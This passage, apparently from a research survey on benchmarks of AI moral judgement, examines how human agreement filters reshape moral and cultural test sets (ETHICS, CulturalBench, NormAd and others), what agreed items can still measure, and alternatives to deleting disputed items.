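Another difficulty is that the models' original moral answers matched the key only 50.3% of the time, which is what guessing would achieve. If a model's answers have no connection to the key, a note pointing towards the key should affect them no differently from one pointing away, so the ratio should be close to 1 for any selection of items. Removing the questions on which models disagreed raised accuracy from 69% to 78% on factual questions, but only to 51% on moral ones. Models that agree with one another and still match the key only half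 the time may be reacting to something other than the moral content, such as the order or format of the options. Kim and Flanigan instead think that models lack a stable moral standard against which to check the pressure, and their filtering result fits either explanation.

### A rough estimate for moral dilemmas

None of these moral studies deletes the items whose labels people reject and then scores the same models on both versions of the benchmark. But the Moral Dilemma Dataset allows a rough estimate, because it includes dilemmas at every level of agreement.

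Suppose a builder showed each dilemma to five new validators and kept it if at least four of them agreed with each other. If the true division of opinion in each band were at its midpoint, this rule would keep about 39% of the most evenly split dilemmas and 98% of the least disputed ones. Two thirds of the dataset would remain, and the most evenly split band would fall from 20% of the original dataset to 12% of what was left.

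The effect on the models' results depends on how the gap changes from band to band. The GPT models' gap averages 0.25 overall and is 0.34 in the most divided band. If it falls in equal steps from there, it must be 0.16 in the least divided band. Under that assumption, the four-of-five rule would lower the average gap from 0.25 to 0.23. Requiring three validators to be unanimous would delete half of the dilemmas and lower it to 0.22. If the builder could remove all 972 of the 1,618 dilemmas on which less than 80% of people agree, the average would fall to about 0.18.

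The ordinary rules have a small effect here because they let so many divisive dilemmas through. Both estimates would change if the gap fell unevenly across the bands, or if validators and Reddit commenters had different views. The estimates also cover only the distance between a model's answers and the spread of human answers. A score against a single answer key could behave quite differently, since a model that always picks the majority's verdict gets full marks on a dilemma that divides people 55 to 45 but still has a gap of 0.45.

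## What happens to items on which cultures disagree?

The rough estimate for the Moral Dilemma Dataset assumed that new validators would divide the same way as Reddit's commenters, but validators from another country may not. If nearly everyone in one country endorses a label and nearly everyone in another rejects it, whether the builder keeps the item depends on where the validators were recruited.

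Suppose a machine labels the invented item "I moved my mother into a care home, although I had a spare room" as "wrong", and 95% of people in population A and 15% in population B agree. If two people from A and one from B judge the item independently, the chance that all three confirm the label is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.15, or about 14%.

| Panel | All three confirm | At least two confirm |
|---|---|---|
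| Three from A | 86% | 99% |
| Two from A, one from B | 14% | 92% |
| One from A, two from B | 2% | 26% |
| Three from B | 0.3% | 6% |

Under the unanimous rule, a builder who recruits only in A will probably publish a local norm as a consensus, while one who recruits in both A and B will probably delete the item. If two votes are enough, a panel of two people from A and one from B usually keeps the item, and the vote from B looks like one person's unusual opinion. Under an agreement rule, two builders could publish the same sentence with opposite answers, each backed by a unanimous panel, because three people from B would all answer "not wrong" 61% of the time.

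The published item doesn't show that A and B differ in any of these cases, and pooled votes wouldn't show it either. If the two populations are the same size, 55% of people overall endorse the label, as they would if A and B each split 55 to 45. To tell these situations apart, the builder has to record which population each validator comes from and collect more than three votes. With 20 people from each population, the expected number of endorsements is 19 from A and 3 from B in the first situation, and 11 from each in the second.

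### Indian annotators and the ETHICS labels

Hendrycks and colleagues collected ETHICS from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain. To test whether people elsewhere would give the same answers, they had ten Indian workers on Mechanical Turk relabel each short scenario in the test set for everyday morality. The majority vote, with ties broken at random, matched 93.9% of the published labels. The researchers suspect that many of the mismatches came from idioms and misunderstandings, though they also cite the figure as a sign of some disagreement between cultures.

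This is good evidence that a majority of workers in another country would endorse most of the published labels. It is weaker evidence about how many Indians endorse them, because a majority vote doesn't show how large the majority was. If each Indian worker had only a 74% chance of endorsing each label, a majority of ten would still match about 93.9% of them. The figure would be the same if all ten workers endorsed 93.9% of the labels and rejected the rest. English-speaking workers on an American platform are also a small and unusual part of India's population.

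The check was also limited because the Indian workers saw only scenarios that had already passed the filters. It could find items on which the original annotators agreed and Indians did not, but not items on which Indians agreed and the original annotators did not. A filter run in one country removes items that people there dispute and keeps items disputed only in other countries. For example, an item that divides Americans evenly has at most a 38% chance of passing a four-of-five test, even if 98% of Indians would give the same answer.

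A fuller check would be to show both panels the candidate items before deleting any, and report how many pass with each panel, with both and with neither. Nobody can do this for ETHICS from the researchers' files, because the researchers report in their datasheet (a standard questionnaire about how a dataset was made) that they did not save the raw data.

### Validators from the culture in question

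Builders of cultural-norm benchmarks assume that answers vary by country and tie each item to a specific country. They still need a rule for deciding which items are sound.

*NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to write short stories from etiquette norms for 75 countries. The norms came from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource based on community interviews and expert review. In one story, Michael empties his plate at a friend's dinner party. The label for Egypt is "no" (not acceptable), because guests there should leave a little food to show appreciation.

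Workers from the United States, Mexico and India checked a sample of 300 stories. They could judge stories about Egypt because the researchers showed them the Egyptian rule and asked, among other things, whether the label followed from it. On average they endorsed 84.2% of what they checked. This method sensibly avoids the problem of populations A and B, since a Mexican worker can apply an Egyptian rule without sharing it. But the worker can't confirm that Egyptians follow the rule, so that part of the label depends on the Cultural Atlas. Rao and colleagues also had graduate students from India, China and South Korea judge 12 stories for each country, knowing only the country and the general value at stake. Their majority answers matched 91.6% of the labels, which is encouraging, though this check covered only 36 stories.

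For *CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), people wrote multiple-choice questions about their own customs with help from a language model, and five validators from the same country or region answered each question. The validators had to hold the region's nationality and have mainly lived there before the age of 18. The researchers kept a question only if at least four of the five chose the same answer. This cut more than 3,000 questions to 1,696, a loss of at least 43%.

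Validators could choose several answers to a question, which saved some items that would otherwise have looked disputed. For example, if validators had to pick one utensil that Chinese people usually use, some might choose chopsticks and others a spoon, even though they all agree about the facts. In the finished set, 142 questions have more than one answer that each received at least four votes.

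The loss was larger in *NormViz* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026), a set of paired images for 16 countries. In one pair, a guest in Japan gives a plate decorated with either three fish or four. Four is offensive because the word for it sounds like the word for "death". Three people from the country labelled each image as appropriate, inappropriate or neutral, and the researchers kept 3,272 of 8,456 pairs. The 61% loss doesn't measure disagreement about norms, because they also dropped pairs in which a picture didn't match its description or both images received the same label. They took their norms from *CulturalBench*, *NormAd* and a third benchmark, so questions that had failed the four-of-five rule in *CulturalBench* never reached their validators.

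### A norm that several cultures share

A different question about norms is whom they bind. Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeBench*, sorted norms into universal ones, such as the ban on torture, and ones specific to a culture, such as the Chinese rule against sticking chopsticks upright in rice. Three annotators reviewed each norm, and it stayed if two of them confirmed the label it had been given in advance. This confirmation rule reduced 4,345 candidates to 3,323, a loss of 24%. (The researchers also describe removing duplicates after the vote, but give 3,323 as the total both before and after, so the loss may include some duplicates.)

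The two labels leave no place for a norm that several cultures share and others don't. The chopsticks rule is an example, since Japanese etiquette has it too. The annotators for specific norms came from the source culture, so they were qualified to confirm that a rule exists there, but not to judge which other cultures follow it. In one of the tests, linking a specific norm to any country other than its source counts as an error. If Japan were among the options for the chopsticks rule, a model that correctly linked the rule to Japan would be marked wrong.

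The annotators were unanimous on 93.0% of the retained universal norms and on at least 98.6% of the retained specific norms in every region. When two annotators labelled 100 norms from scratch, half of each kind, their kappa was 0.78, which corresponds to agreement on roughly 89 norms. Some of the difference probably comes from selection, and some may come from asking people to confirm a proposed label.

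The same threshold can also remove more items from some cultures than from others. In *Macaron* (2026), a reasoning benchmark covering 20 cultural contexts, three native verifiers all chose the same answer on 94.8% of the Chinese items but 87.0% of the South African ones. A rule requiring unanimity would have deleted 13% of the South African items and about 5% of the Chinese ones. *Macaron* instead revised the items that a majority found wrong or ambiguous.

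### Keeping the difference as the answer

Evaluations built on opinion surveys test whether models can predict how opinions differ between countries. *EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) used the World Values Survey, in which people in 55 countries rated 19 kinds of behaviour, such as divorce and cheating on taxes, from "never justifiable" to "always justifiable". The study averaged each country's answers on each topic and compared the resulting 1,045 averages with the scores predicted by 20 language models. For the care-home item, this approach would produce one target for A and another for B, and a model that predicted the same opinion in both places would be wrong about at least one.

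On average, the models' predictions had a correlation of 0.82 with the survey in Western regions and 0.61 elsewhere. If the researchers had kept only topics on which all countries agree, little variation between countries would have been left to predict. However, the scores measure something narrower than a model's values, because a model can correctly predict what most people in a country think about divorce and still give every user the same advice.

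National averages also hide disagreement within a country. A score at the midpoint of the scale could mean that everyone is undecided or that half the country takes each extreme. The score depends, too, on how a study treats missing answers. *EvalMORAAL* counts a refusal or "don't know" as the midpoint. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) describes setting such answers to 0 on a scale from 1 to 10 before averaging. A refusal then counts as harsher disapproval than "never justifiable". If a tenth of a country's respondents decline to answer and the others average 5, the country's score falls to 4.5.

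Filtering can return when researchers turn survey topics into scenarios. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026), raters checked whether 300 scenarios fitted their survey topic and were neutral between the two options. Majorities accepted 296. All four failures were among the 150 scenarios about traditional and secular values, mainly because raters disputed the neutrality of some about religion. Requiring unanimity would have removed 61 of the 300. Four failures are too few to establish a pattern, but countries differ a great deal on religion, so a stricter rule could easily remove items that a cross-cultural test needs.

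Researchers can also select for items on which cultures disagree. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, recruited more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants answered a question only if they rated it highly for importance in their culture, realism and distinctiveness (whether their culture's judgement would differ from that of others). This keeps many of the items that a mixed panel would delete. It also exaggerates the differences between cultures, so the resulting questions are unsuitable for estimating how often cultures disagree about morality in general.

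### Minorities within one country

A national panel can have the same problem as an international one. Suppose a tenth of a country's people belong to a religion that forbids cremation, and a machine labels the item "I had my father cremated" as "not wrong". If 95% of the majority and 5% of the minority endorse that label, 86% of the whole country endorses it. Three randomly chosen validators include nobody from the minority 73% of the time. A rule that requires two of the three to confirm the label keeps it 95% of the time, even though almost all of the minority disagree with it.

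If the machine had labelled the same item "wrong", as the minority would, the rule would delete it 95% of the time. The minority's view can also disappear when most other people have no settled opinion. If the majority splits evenly and 95% of the minority endorses the label, three random validators all confirm it only 16% of the time.

In *CulturalBench*, some questions about Welsh customs failed the four-of-five rule because the validators represented the United Kingdom as a whole, and people living in England may not know the answer. Most responses to such questions were "I don't have knowledge", so Chiu and colleagues sent the questions to a second panel from the group concerned, such as residents of Wales. They could do this only for the United Kingdom and the United States, because their recruitment platform offered no finer categories for most other countries. In Bangladesh, the platform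 had fewer than 30 active annotators.

The Welsh questions tested knowledge of customs, and a validator who doesn't know a custom can say so. But a validator who rejects a minority's moral view will usually vote against it, and nothing in that vote indicates that another panel might have voted differently. *CulturalBench* is therefore evidence that a national panel can discard what a smaller group knows, but only indirect evidence about moral verdicts.

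To measure the effect on moral items, researchers need each validator's individual votes and group. Yao and colleagues kept such records and recruited across age, gender, region and ethnicity. They found that estimates of a community's values shifted when they used only some of its subgroups. This supports the worry about narrow panels, but they compared distributions of values and did not test how many items a majority rule would delete.

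*Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) objects more broadly that disagreement is a basic feature of cultural life, and that benchmarks which take a majority vote as the truth treat it as noise. One of its examples is *NormAd*, which doesn't quite fit the criticism because its labels come from the Cultural Atlas and not from a vote, but the result is similar. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the Atlas captures only the dominant account of each country and leaves out variation between regions and social classes.

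Recruiting more people at random is an expensive remedy. A builder would have to recruit about 1,000 people to get 100 validators from a group that makes up a tenth of the population. Recruiting those 100 directly from the group costs far less, but the builder has to know in advance which groups might differ.

### Aiming at one community on purpose

A benchmark doesn't have to represent everyone. A hospital in Jakarta may want to know whether an assistant understands its patients' expectations, and votes from people in Toronto would make the answer less useful. For the well-being scenarios in ETHICS, Hendrycks and colleagues told workers to rank experiences from the perspective of a typical person from the US. Given that instruction, it would be a mistake to delete an item because Indians would rank it differently.

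A builder who takes this course should name the community along with the score, and describe how the validators were recruited and which parts of it they came from. Readers also need the number of rejected items by topic, and the votes by group if the panel was mixed. Otherwise they can't tell whether the community agreed about family duties or whether the filter removed most of the questions on that subject. Hendrycks and colleagues name their annotators' countries and call for more communities in future work, but their title refers to "shared human values", a claim that a panel from three English-speaking countries can't establish.

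Some builders will object that a moral label shouldn't depend on any population's approval. If most people in B accepted torture, the builder might reasonably keep the label "wrong", and Liang and colleagues draw some of their universal norms from human-rights declarations for a similar reason. But then the label is justified by a treaty or an argument, and validators can check only whether the item applies that treaty or argument correctly. If the builder deletes the item because people in B reject the norm, the benchmark can no longer test whether a model upholds the norm for users there.

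## What can a benchmark of agreed items still measure?

Deleting every disputed item leaves a narrower but still useful benchmark. Nearly everyone would label an item such as "I emptied my grandmother's bank account while she was in hospital and spent the money on a holiday" "wrong". A model that answers "not wrong" has made a mistake, and nobody has to settle a moral dispute to establish that.

### Plain wrongs, regressions and a minimum standard

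Agreed items are good for detecting regressions, which are losses of ability when a developer updates a model. If a model matches 570 of 579 labels before an update and 540 afterwards, it has become worse at something almost everyone would want from it. A similar fall on contested items would be harder to interpret, because the model might only have moved from one defensible view to another.

A developer can also use agreed items as a minimum standard that a model must meet before release. Failing the standard is more informative than meeting it. If a model matches all 579 labels, its error rate on similar items is probably below about one in 190 (with 95% confidence). At that rate it could still give some 5,000 bad answers to a million such questions, and the result covers only situations like those in the test. A pass mark of 100% would also be too strict for most filtered benchmarks. Some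 contested items remain even after unanimous confirmation (65 of 579 in the invented benchmark), so a perfect score would require a model to match labels that many people reject.

### What the remaining items leave open

Once the contested items are gone, the benchmark says little about how a model weighs one value against another. As a simple illustration, suppose a model gives honesty a weight w and other people's welfare a weight 1 − w. It rates how far an act serves each, as h and k, and approves of the act if

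wh + (1 − w)k > 0.

A cruel lie harms both values, so h = −1 and k = −1, and the weighted sum is −1 for any w. A white lie about a friend's haircut has h = −1 and k = 1, so the model approves only if w is below one half. People disagree about white lies, so a strict filter will probably delete this item. Without it, a model that gives honesty a tenth of the weight gets the same score as one that gives it nine tenths.

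Agreed items do set some limits on the weights when much more is at stake on one side. Most people would approve of a lie that saves a stranger from a murderer. With h = −1 and k = 20, a model disapproves only if honesty gets more than about 95% of the weight. The item would identify a model that weights honesty that heavily, but it couldn't distinguish among models that give honesty less weight.

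The benchmark also can't show whether a model is uncertain when it should be, because the filter removed the unclear and contested items, where doubt is appropriate. On the retained items, nearly everyone agrees and the text contains all the relevant facts, so confidence is appropriate and a model that is always confident does well.

Agreed items can also partly test the related ability to recognise disagreement. They can detect a model that claims people are divided over stealing from a grandmother, but not one that claims everyone agrees about eating meat. Hendrycks and colleagues could test this ability only because they had kept some disputed posts. Agreed items would also miss the firm verdicts that several newer models give on evenly divided dilemmas.

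The score also cannot show whose values a model follows. If populations A and B agree on every retained item, a model that follows A and one that follows B will score the same, though the item about the mother's care home would have distinguished them. These limits follow from what the filter removes, so no experiment is needed to establish them. Their practical importance depends on how many disputed items the filter removed.

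### When a test covers too little

Psychologists have long had names for these problems. A construct is the quality that a test is meant to measure, such as mathematical knowledge or moral judgement. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) describes two main threats to the meaning of a score. Construct underrepresentation occurs when the test leaves out important parts of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when the score also depends on something other than the construct. For example, difficult prose in a history test gives weak readers scores that are too low for their knowledge of history, while stray clues in the questions can make scores too high.

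A set of items about theft, assault and fraud covers only part of moral judgement, which also includes deciding what to do when honesty conflicts with kindness. The same items may represent "recognising plain wrongs" quite well. Messick treats validity as a property of what people conclude from a score, not of the test itself, so a builder can fix part of the problem by giving the benchmark a narrower name.

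Making a test more reliable, which here means making its items give more consistent results, improves it up to a point, but further gains in reliability make it less valid. This is called the attenuation paradox. *What is The Attenuation Paradox?* (Engelhard, 1993) traces the idea to the 1940s and credits Jane Loevinger with naming it in 1954. The psychometrician Ledyard Tucker described the extreme case in 1946. If every item were perfectly reliable, anyone who passed one would pass them all, so the only possible scores would be zero and full marks.

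Selecting items for consistency could narrow what a moral benchmark measures. Suppose a builder starts with 100 items on honesty, loyalty, fairness and care, and keeps the 30 that models most often get right or wrong together. If most of those 30 concern theft, the benchmark will measure almost nothing about loyalty, even though its scores will be very consistent because a model that recognises one theft will usually recognise the next.

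Steger, Jankowsky and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Hell Is Paved With Good Intentions*, produced this effect with a test of health knowledge. An algorithm selected 75 questions from a pool of 241, with 15 from each of five areas. When it was told to maximise consistency, 12 of the 15 questions on healthy behaviour were about nutrition, and none were about hygiene or the effects of drugs. The average correlation between questions in the same area was 0.28 in this version, compared with 0.05 in one selected for broad coverage. A third version balanced the two aims, reaching 0.18 with a wider range of topics than the first. Steger and colleagues had no separate measure of health to show which version predicts it best, so their results are evidence only of narrower content. They advise builders who can't keep the full range of topics to reconsider the test's name.

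The size of the paradox was disputed from the start. Lord (1954), in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, argued that the usual correlation coefficient is unsuitable for studying it. With a suitable coefficient, the paradox still occurs, but over a smaller range.

The paradox applies to human filtering only by analogy. Loevinger asked whether test takers who pass one item also pass another, while a confirmation rule depends on whether people agree about a single item. The retained items could all be undisputed and still cover promises, cruelty and fairness, and different models could fail different ones. Filtering narrows the content mainly when people disagree more about some topics than others, as they probably do about loyalty compared with theft.

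### The same verdict for different reasons

Two people can give the same verdict for different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* compared verdicts and reasons on 500 items from ETHICS, 100 from each of its five themes. The researchers selected short, clear items and avoided those that a reader could settle from the wording or from what is factually plausible. Three annotators from a pool of five with a broadly Central European background judged each item afresh. Seven models, including the frontier models Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, followed the same instructions.

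The frontier models matched the annotators' majority verdict on 88.3% to 88.9% of the items, and pairs of annotators agreed with each other 88.1% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first compares a model with a majority and the second compares one person with another. By the formula used earlier for the everyday dilemmas, a pairwise agreement of 88.1% means that all three annotators agreed on about 82% of the items. On the other 18%, a model has to disagree with at least one annotator. A model that matches the majority on 88.9% of the items could therefore agree with a randomly chosen annotator anywhere from 83% to 90% of the time, depending on which items it gets wrong. It could agree with a typical annotator slightly more often than the annotators agree with each other, or clearly less often.

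The kappa values don't settle this either. Kappa is up to 0.857 for the frontier models and 0.755 for people, although raw agreement is almost the same. These values imply chance agreement of about 22% and 51%, so they can't have been calculated in the same way.

The researchers excluded items with no usable majority from the denominator. Judging by their percentages, this removed only three of the 500 items, so it could have changed a model's score by about half a percentage point at most. The roughly 90 items with two-to-one votes stayed in, so the comparison is not restricted to items on which everyone agreed.

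For three of the themes, people and models also chose reasons from fixed lists. When they judged an everyday act wrong, they could select one or more of ten principles, including harm, truthfulness, promise-keeping and respect. The researchers measured the overlap between two answers by dividing the number of principles in both by the number in at least one. For the other two kinds of reason, the table shows how often two answers were the same.

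| Reasons compared | People with each other | Frontier models with each other | People with all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, everyday morality | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 |
| Principles, duties | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 |
| Status of an excuse, duties | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.537 |
| Reason, justice | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.648 |

On everyday morality, people's reasons overlapped with models' at 0.35 and with other people's at 0.42, so most of the distance between a person's reasons and a model's would also exist between two people's. The study identifies the principles for duties as the strongest divergence because overlap with models is lowest there, at 0.235. But people's overlap with each other is also lowest there, and the gap between the two figures is only 0.03. The frontier models' reasons were much more similar to one another than people's were, though their verdicts were only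 slightly more uniform.

Annotators and models differ more clearly in their choice of reasons. For items about duties, the annotators most often described an excuse as "irrelevant" (37.9%), while the frontier models labelled excuses "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time. In one item, someone who is asked whether they should pay cash at a toll booth answers, "No because I stole this car." All three annotators and every model rejected the excuse, but two of the annotators labelled it irrelevant to the duty, while every model labelled it morally wrong.

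A benchmark that scores only verdicts would treat these answers as identical, although they could lead to different verdicts elsewhere. Suppose the speaker had answered, "No, because I gave blood this morning." Someone checking for relevance would reject this excuse too, but a model looking for wrongdoing would find none and might accept it. Most people would presumably reject the excuse, so the item would survive a filter. By varying the reasons in this way, a benchmark builder can use agreed items to detect some differences that a single verdict doesn't show. The study didn't run such a test, and its researchers warn that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict.

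Agreed items can also show where humans and models reach different verdicts. For example, all three annotators found it reasonable for someone who had sold a customer a nice truck to feel entitled to good publicity from that customer, but the frontier models found it unreasonable. Three votes from a pool of five people are weak evidence of a general human view, but they are enough to justify collecting more votes on the item.

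### When people agree on a poor question

Agreement on an answer doesn't guarantee that the question is sound. In *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024) relabelled 100 randomly chosen prompts from each of the three ETHICS themes named after moral theories: deontology (duties), utilitarianism (well-being) and virtue ethics. Both have professional training as philosophers. Crowdworkers had already approved these prompts under Hendrycks and colleagues' rules.

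| Problem | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|
| The philosophers' label differs from the published one | 19% | Not reported |
| The prompt needs more context | 17% | 8% |
| Knowing what is physically impossible is enough to answer | Not reported | 18% |

The percentages can't be added because one prompt may have several problems. The last row is the clearest case of agreement on a poor question. In an invented example, someone says they can't walk the dog because it has turned into a chair. Every validator will reject the excuse, and so will a model with no grasp of duty. Messick's term for this is construct-irrelevant easiness. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* supports the criticism. It uses its own curated set partly because readers could answer many ETHICS items without moral judgement.

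The 19% in the first row is a rate of disagreement, and the philosophers may not have been right each time. The utilitarianism labels record which of two experiences workers thought a typical American would find more pleasant. Training in philosophy doesn't make someone better at predicting that. With 100 prompts, the figure also has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin make a more basic objection, that the themes may not measure the moral theories they are named after. Many utilitarians reject hedonism, the version of utilitarianism in which only pleasure and pain matter. Rule utilitarians also follow rules, chosen for their good consequences, so a model could do well on the deontology theme without reasoning as a deontologist would. Validators can't catch this problem because they see one item at a time and nobody asks them whether the theme's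 name fits.

### Moral judgement or general ability

If people can answer many agreed items without moral judgement, the benchmark might mainly measure how well a model understands text. The usual evidence is a correlation reported in *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2024). The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. They standardised the scores and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination that varies most across models, which gave each model a capability score. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking on ETHICS matched their ranking on capability.

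Models' ETHICS scores had a correlation of 82.2% with their combined scores on the capability tests, where 100% means identical rankings. ETHICS scores also had a correlation of 81.6% with the amount of computation used to train each model, among models for which the researchers had an estimate. Pairs of capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%, but a score usually correlates more strongly with a good average than with another single test. The combined score accounts for 70.8% of the variation in the capability tests, which implies that a typical capability test has a correlation of about 84% with it. ETHICS therefore behaved much like another test of general ability.

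More recent studies have examined other safety benchmarks but have not recalculated the figure for ETHICS. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests models' tendency towards unsafe actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general ability and safety. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found that such results depend heavily on the choice of models. The correlation between capability and a misalignment measure was −0.45 among its original 21 models and +0.07 among 19 added later. The ETHICS figure also comes from one selection of models, all from 2024 or earlier, so it may not hold for current ones.

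Even a correlation that held for every model wouldn't prove that agreed items mainly measure comprehension. More capable models have usually been trained on more text about right and wrong, and their developers may have trained them more thoroughly to give accepted answers. Either difference would produce the same correlation.

Ren and colleagues provide a better test with BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. One version of its questions gives enough information to identify the right person. The other leaves that information out, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. Scores had a correlation with capability of 76.8% on the first version and −37.3% on the second. Both versions cover the same topics, so the difference must come from what the questions require. This supports the idea that a test tracks capability when understanding the text is enough to find the answer. However, the second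 version also has an agreed answer, and more capable models tended to do worse on it, so agreement alone doesn't make a test a measure of comprehension.

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's open Gemma model matched the majority on 85.9% of all items, and the 12-billion version on 78.5%. The whole difference comes from the utilitarianism theme, where the smaller model scored 50.5%, about chance level, and the larger one 87.9%. Yet the smaller model matched 91% of the verdicts on everyday morality, so it evidently understood short moral scenarios. It may have struggled to compare two options, which would be a case of irrelevant difficulty. On justice, the larger model did worse, with 73% against 81%, although with 100 items a gap of that size could be chance.

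A more direct test would measure understanding and judgement separately on the same items. Before asking for a verdict, researchers could ask each model who took the money, whose it was and whether the owner knew. They could then compare verdicts only on items whose facts all the models had understood. If the more capable models lost their lead on those items, comprehension would explain that lead. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar comparison in a large human study of persuasion, where the advantage of larger models mostly disappeared after the researchers accounted for basic task completion, such as staying on topic. None of the studies of ETHICS discussed here made such a comparison.

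A good score on agreed items requires more than comprehension, because a model that understood every item and always gave the opposite verdict would score zero. The correlation describes differences among the models that researchers happened to test. As Messick points out, scores depend on who takes a test as well as on its items. Developers generally train their models to give accepted answers to plain moral questions, so understanding may account for much of the remaining differences in their scores. If someone retrained one of those models to excuse theft, its score on items about theft would fall sharply while its comprehension stayed the same.

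## What can be done with rejected items instead of deleting them?

A benchmark containing only items that validators agreed on would catch a model that excuses theft. But a builder who wants to learn how a model handles white lies or moving a mother to a care home has to keep some of the items that validators rejected, in a form that can still be scored. Builders have tried several ways to do this, some of them only on language tasks.

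### Repairing the text

Two annotators independently chose a moral for each of the 709 fables in the test *MORABLES*, and could mark several options if they found them equally good. When both got a fable wrong, the researchers reviewed it by hand and wrote new options where necessary. They replaced options for 152 fables, about a fifth of the set, and kept all 709 fables.

The first round alone took 1,418 readings. A rule that requires two wrong answers also misses many disputed fables, because if 30% of readers would choose a different moral, two independent annotators would both do so only 9% of the time.

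As well as rewording items, the researchers replaced morals that reflected outdated values with updated ones that fitted the story. This is sensible in a reading test, where a distasteful answer might put readers off the correct option, but it could weaken a test of values. Suppose a fable teaches that servants should never question their masters, and a benchmark builder changes the moral to "be patient with difficult people". Annotators will agree more readily, but the item no longer tests whether a model can recognise a moral that it wouldn't endorse.

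Repairing an item can also be a hidden way of deleting it. Adding "from animals that I tormented first" to the item about eating meat would produce agreement, but only by replacing a dispute about meat with a clear case of cruelty. A builder should therefore repair an item only if validators asked for a missing fact, and should keep the original text.

### Sending disputes to experts

*D2VBench* contains 10,000 everyday dilemmas in Chinese. Two annotators first judged whether each dilemma was clear and close to daily life. Later, two annotators judged whether its four possible actions were reasonable and fitted the question. At both stages, each annotator answered "qualified" or "unqualified", and a value expert decided when they disagreed. The finished set alone required at least 40,000 judgements from annotators, not counting the experts' decisions.

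The experts judged whether an item was well made, not which action was right, and the builders still discarded dilemmas that failed. Adjudication suits questions of quality because an expert can explain why a dilemma is confused and can restore a good one that a careless annotator rejected. On a contested moral verdict, one expert adds only one more opinion. If 60% of people call an act wrong and experts divide the same way, a single expert will contradict the majority 40% of the time.

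The experts also had an influence before any dispute arose, because annotators had to label 50 samples and reach a kappa of at least 0.75 against the experts' answers to qualify. This test checks that annotators understand the guidelines, but people selected for agreeing with the experts will probably bring them fewer disagreements than a random panel would.

The benchmark applies a moral preference separately, in its scoring. For each dilemma, annotators chose the action that best fits "universal values", and that action gets 1.5 times the weight of the others. A tested model answers freely, two other models match its answer to one or more of the four actions, and the score depends on how many listed considerations the answer covers, such as risks and consequences. The eight tested models ranked in the same order at weights from 1.1 to 1.9. A disputed choice of best action therefore has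 little effect on the ranking, though partly because the score depends more on how thorough an answer is than on which values it follows.

### Letting people set the label

A machine's bad argument can be a useful test item if people label it as bad. In *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) used this approach to test whether language models could serve as moral assistants. GPT-4o and a smaller version of it wrote dilemmas, possible actions and rules of conduct. For each combination of action and rule, the models wrote one argument that the action satisfies the rule and another that it breaks it. Judges from a pool of eight people, all graduate students or above, marked each argument as correct or incorrect.

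The researchers expected many rejections, since at least one argument in each pair should normally be wrong. Of 1,090 arguments, the judges called 561 correct and 436 incorrect. A confirmation rule would have deleted those 436, but here they serve as examples of bad reasoning that a tested model should recognise. The arguments formed 545 pairs, so the judges must have accepted both opposing arguments in at least 16 of them. Their instructions allowed this in rare cases where the rule was vague.

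Judges also flagged 87 arguments as "bad samples", mostly because the argument defended the wrong side. Galatolo and colleagues count these separately, but don't state whether they stayed in the benchmark. An argument for the wrong side may be perfectly sound, so a builder could sometimes move it to the other side of the pair instead of dropping it. (The counts for one side add up to 539 instead of 545, which leaves six arguments without a recorded outcome.)

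These labels record whether an argument works, not whether the act was right. In one dilemma, a doctor helps a terminally ill patient to die, and an argument concludes that he broke a rule requiring him to uphold the sanctity of life. A judge can accept that argument and still think the doctor did the right thing.

At the instructions' estimate of about a minute for two arguments, one verdict on each of the 1,090 takes only around nine hours, but a single vote on a contested argument quite often gives the minority's answer. Most arguments probably received only one verdict, because judges were directed to samples that nobody had labelled yet, and the researchers measured agreement on a subset of more than 200.

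### Publishing contested items separately

A builder can publish contested items as a second set with its own score, instead of using repair, adjudication or relabelling to try to reach a single answer. Hendrycks and colleagues did this with disputed Reddit posts, and Scherrer and colleagues did it with the high-ambiguity half of MoralChoice. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), a competition on subjective judgements such as whether a text is hateful, distinguishes a middle band of items on which 66.6% to 83.3% of annotators agree.

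A builder can't create a set of contested items just by calling all the rejected items contested. In the invented benchmark of 1,000 items, requiring three validators to confirm every label removes 421 items, of which 235 are contested, 100 are mislabelled and 86 are clear. If the builder published all 421 as contested, 44% would be wrongly classified. A model that rightly rejected the 100 bad labels would appear to be taking sides in a moral dispute. The builder first needs the validators' reasons and more votes to tell the contested items from the rest.

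Readers may also ignore the second set and quote only the higher score. Printing the two results side by side makes that harder.

### Releasing what the filter removed

Releasing deleted items takes little extra work, because the builder already has the text and the votes. Liga and colleagues came close to full disclosure, but people had written their items. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) did not remove stories for being divisive. It published 32,766 stories from r/AITA with the number of people who gave each verdict. There were 626,714 judgements in total, and a typical story had eight.

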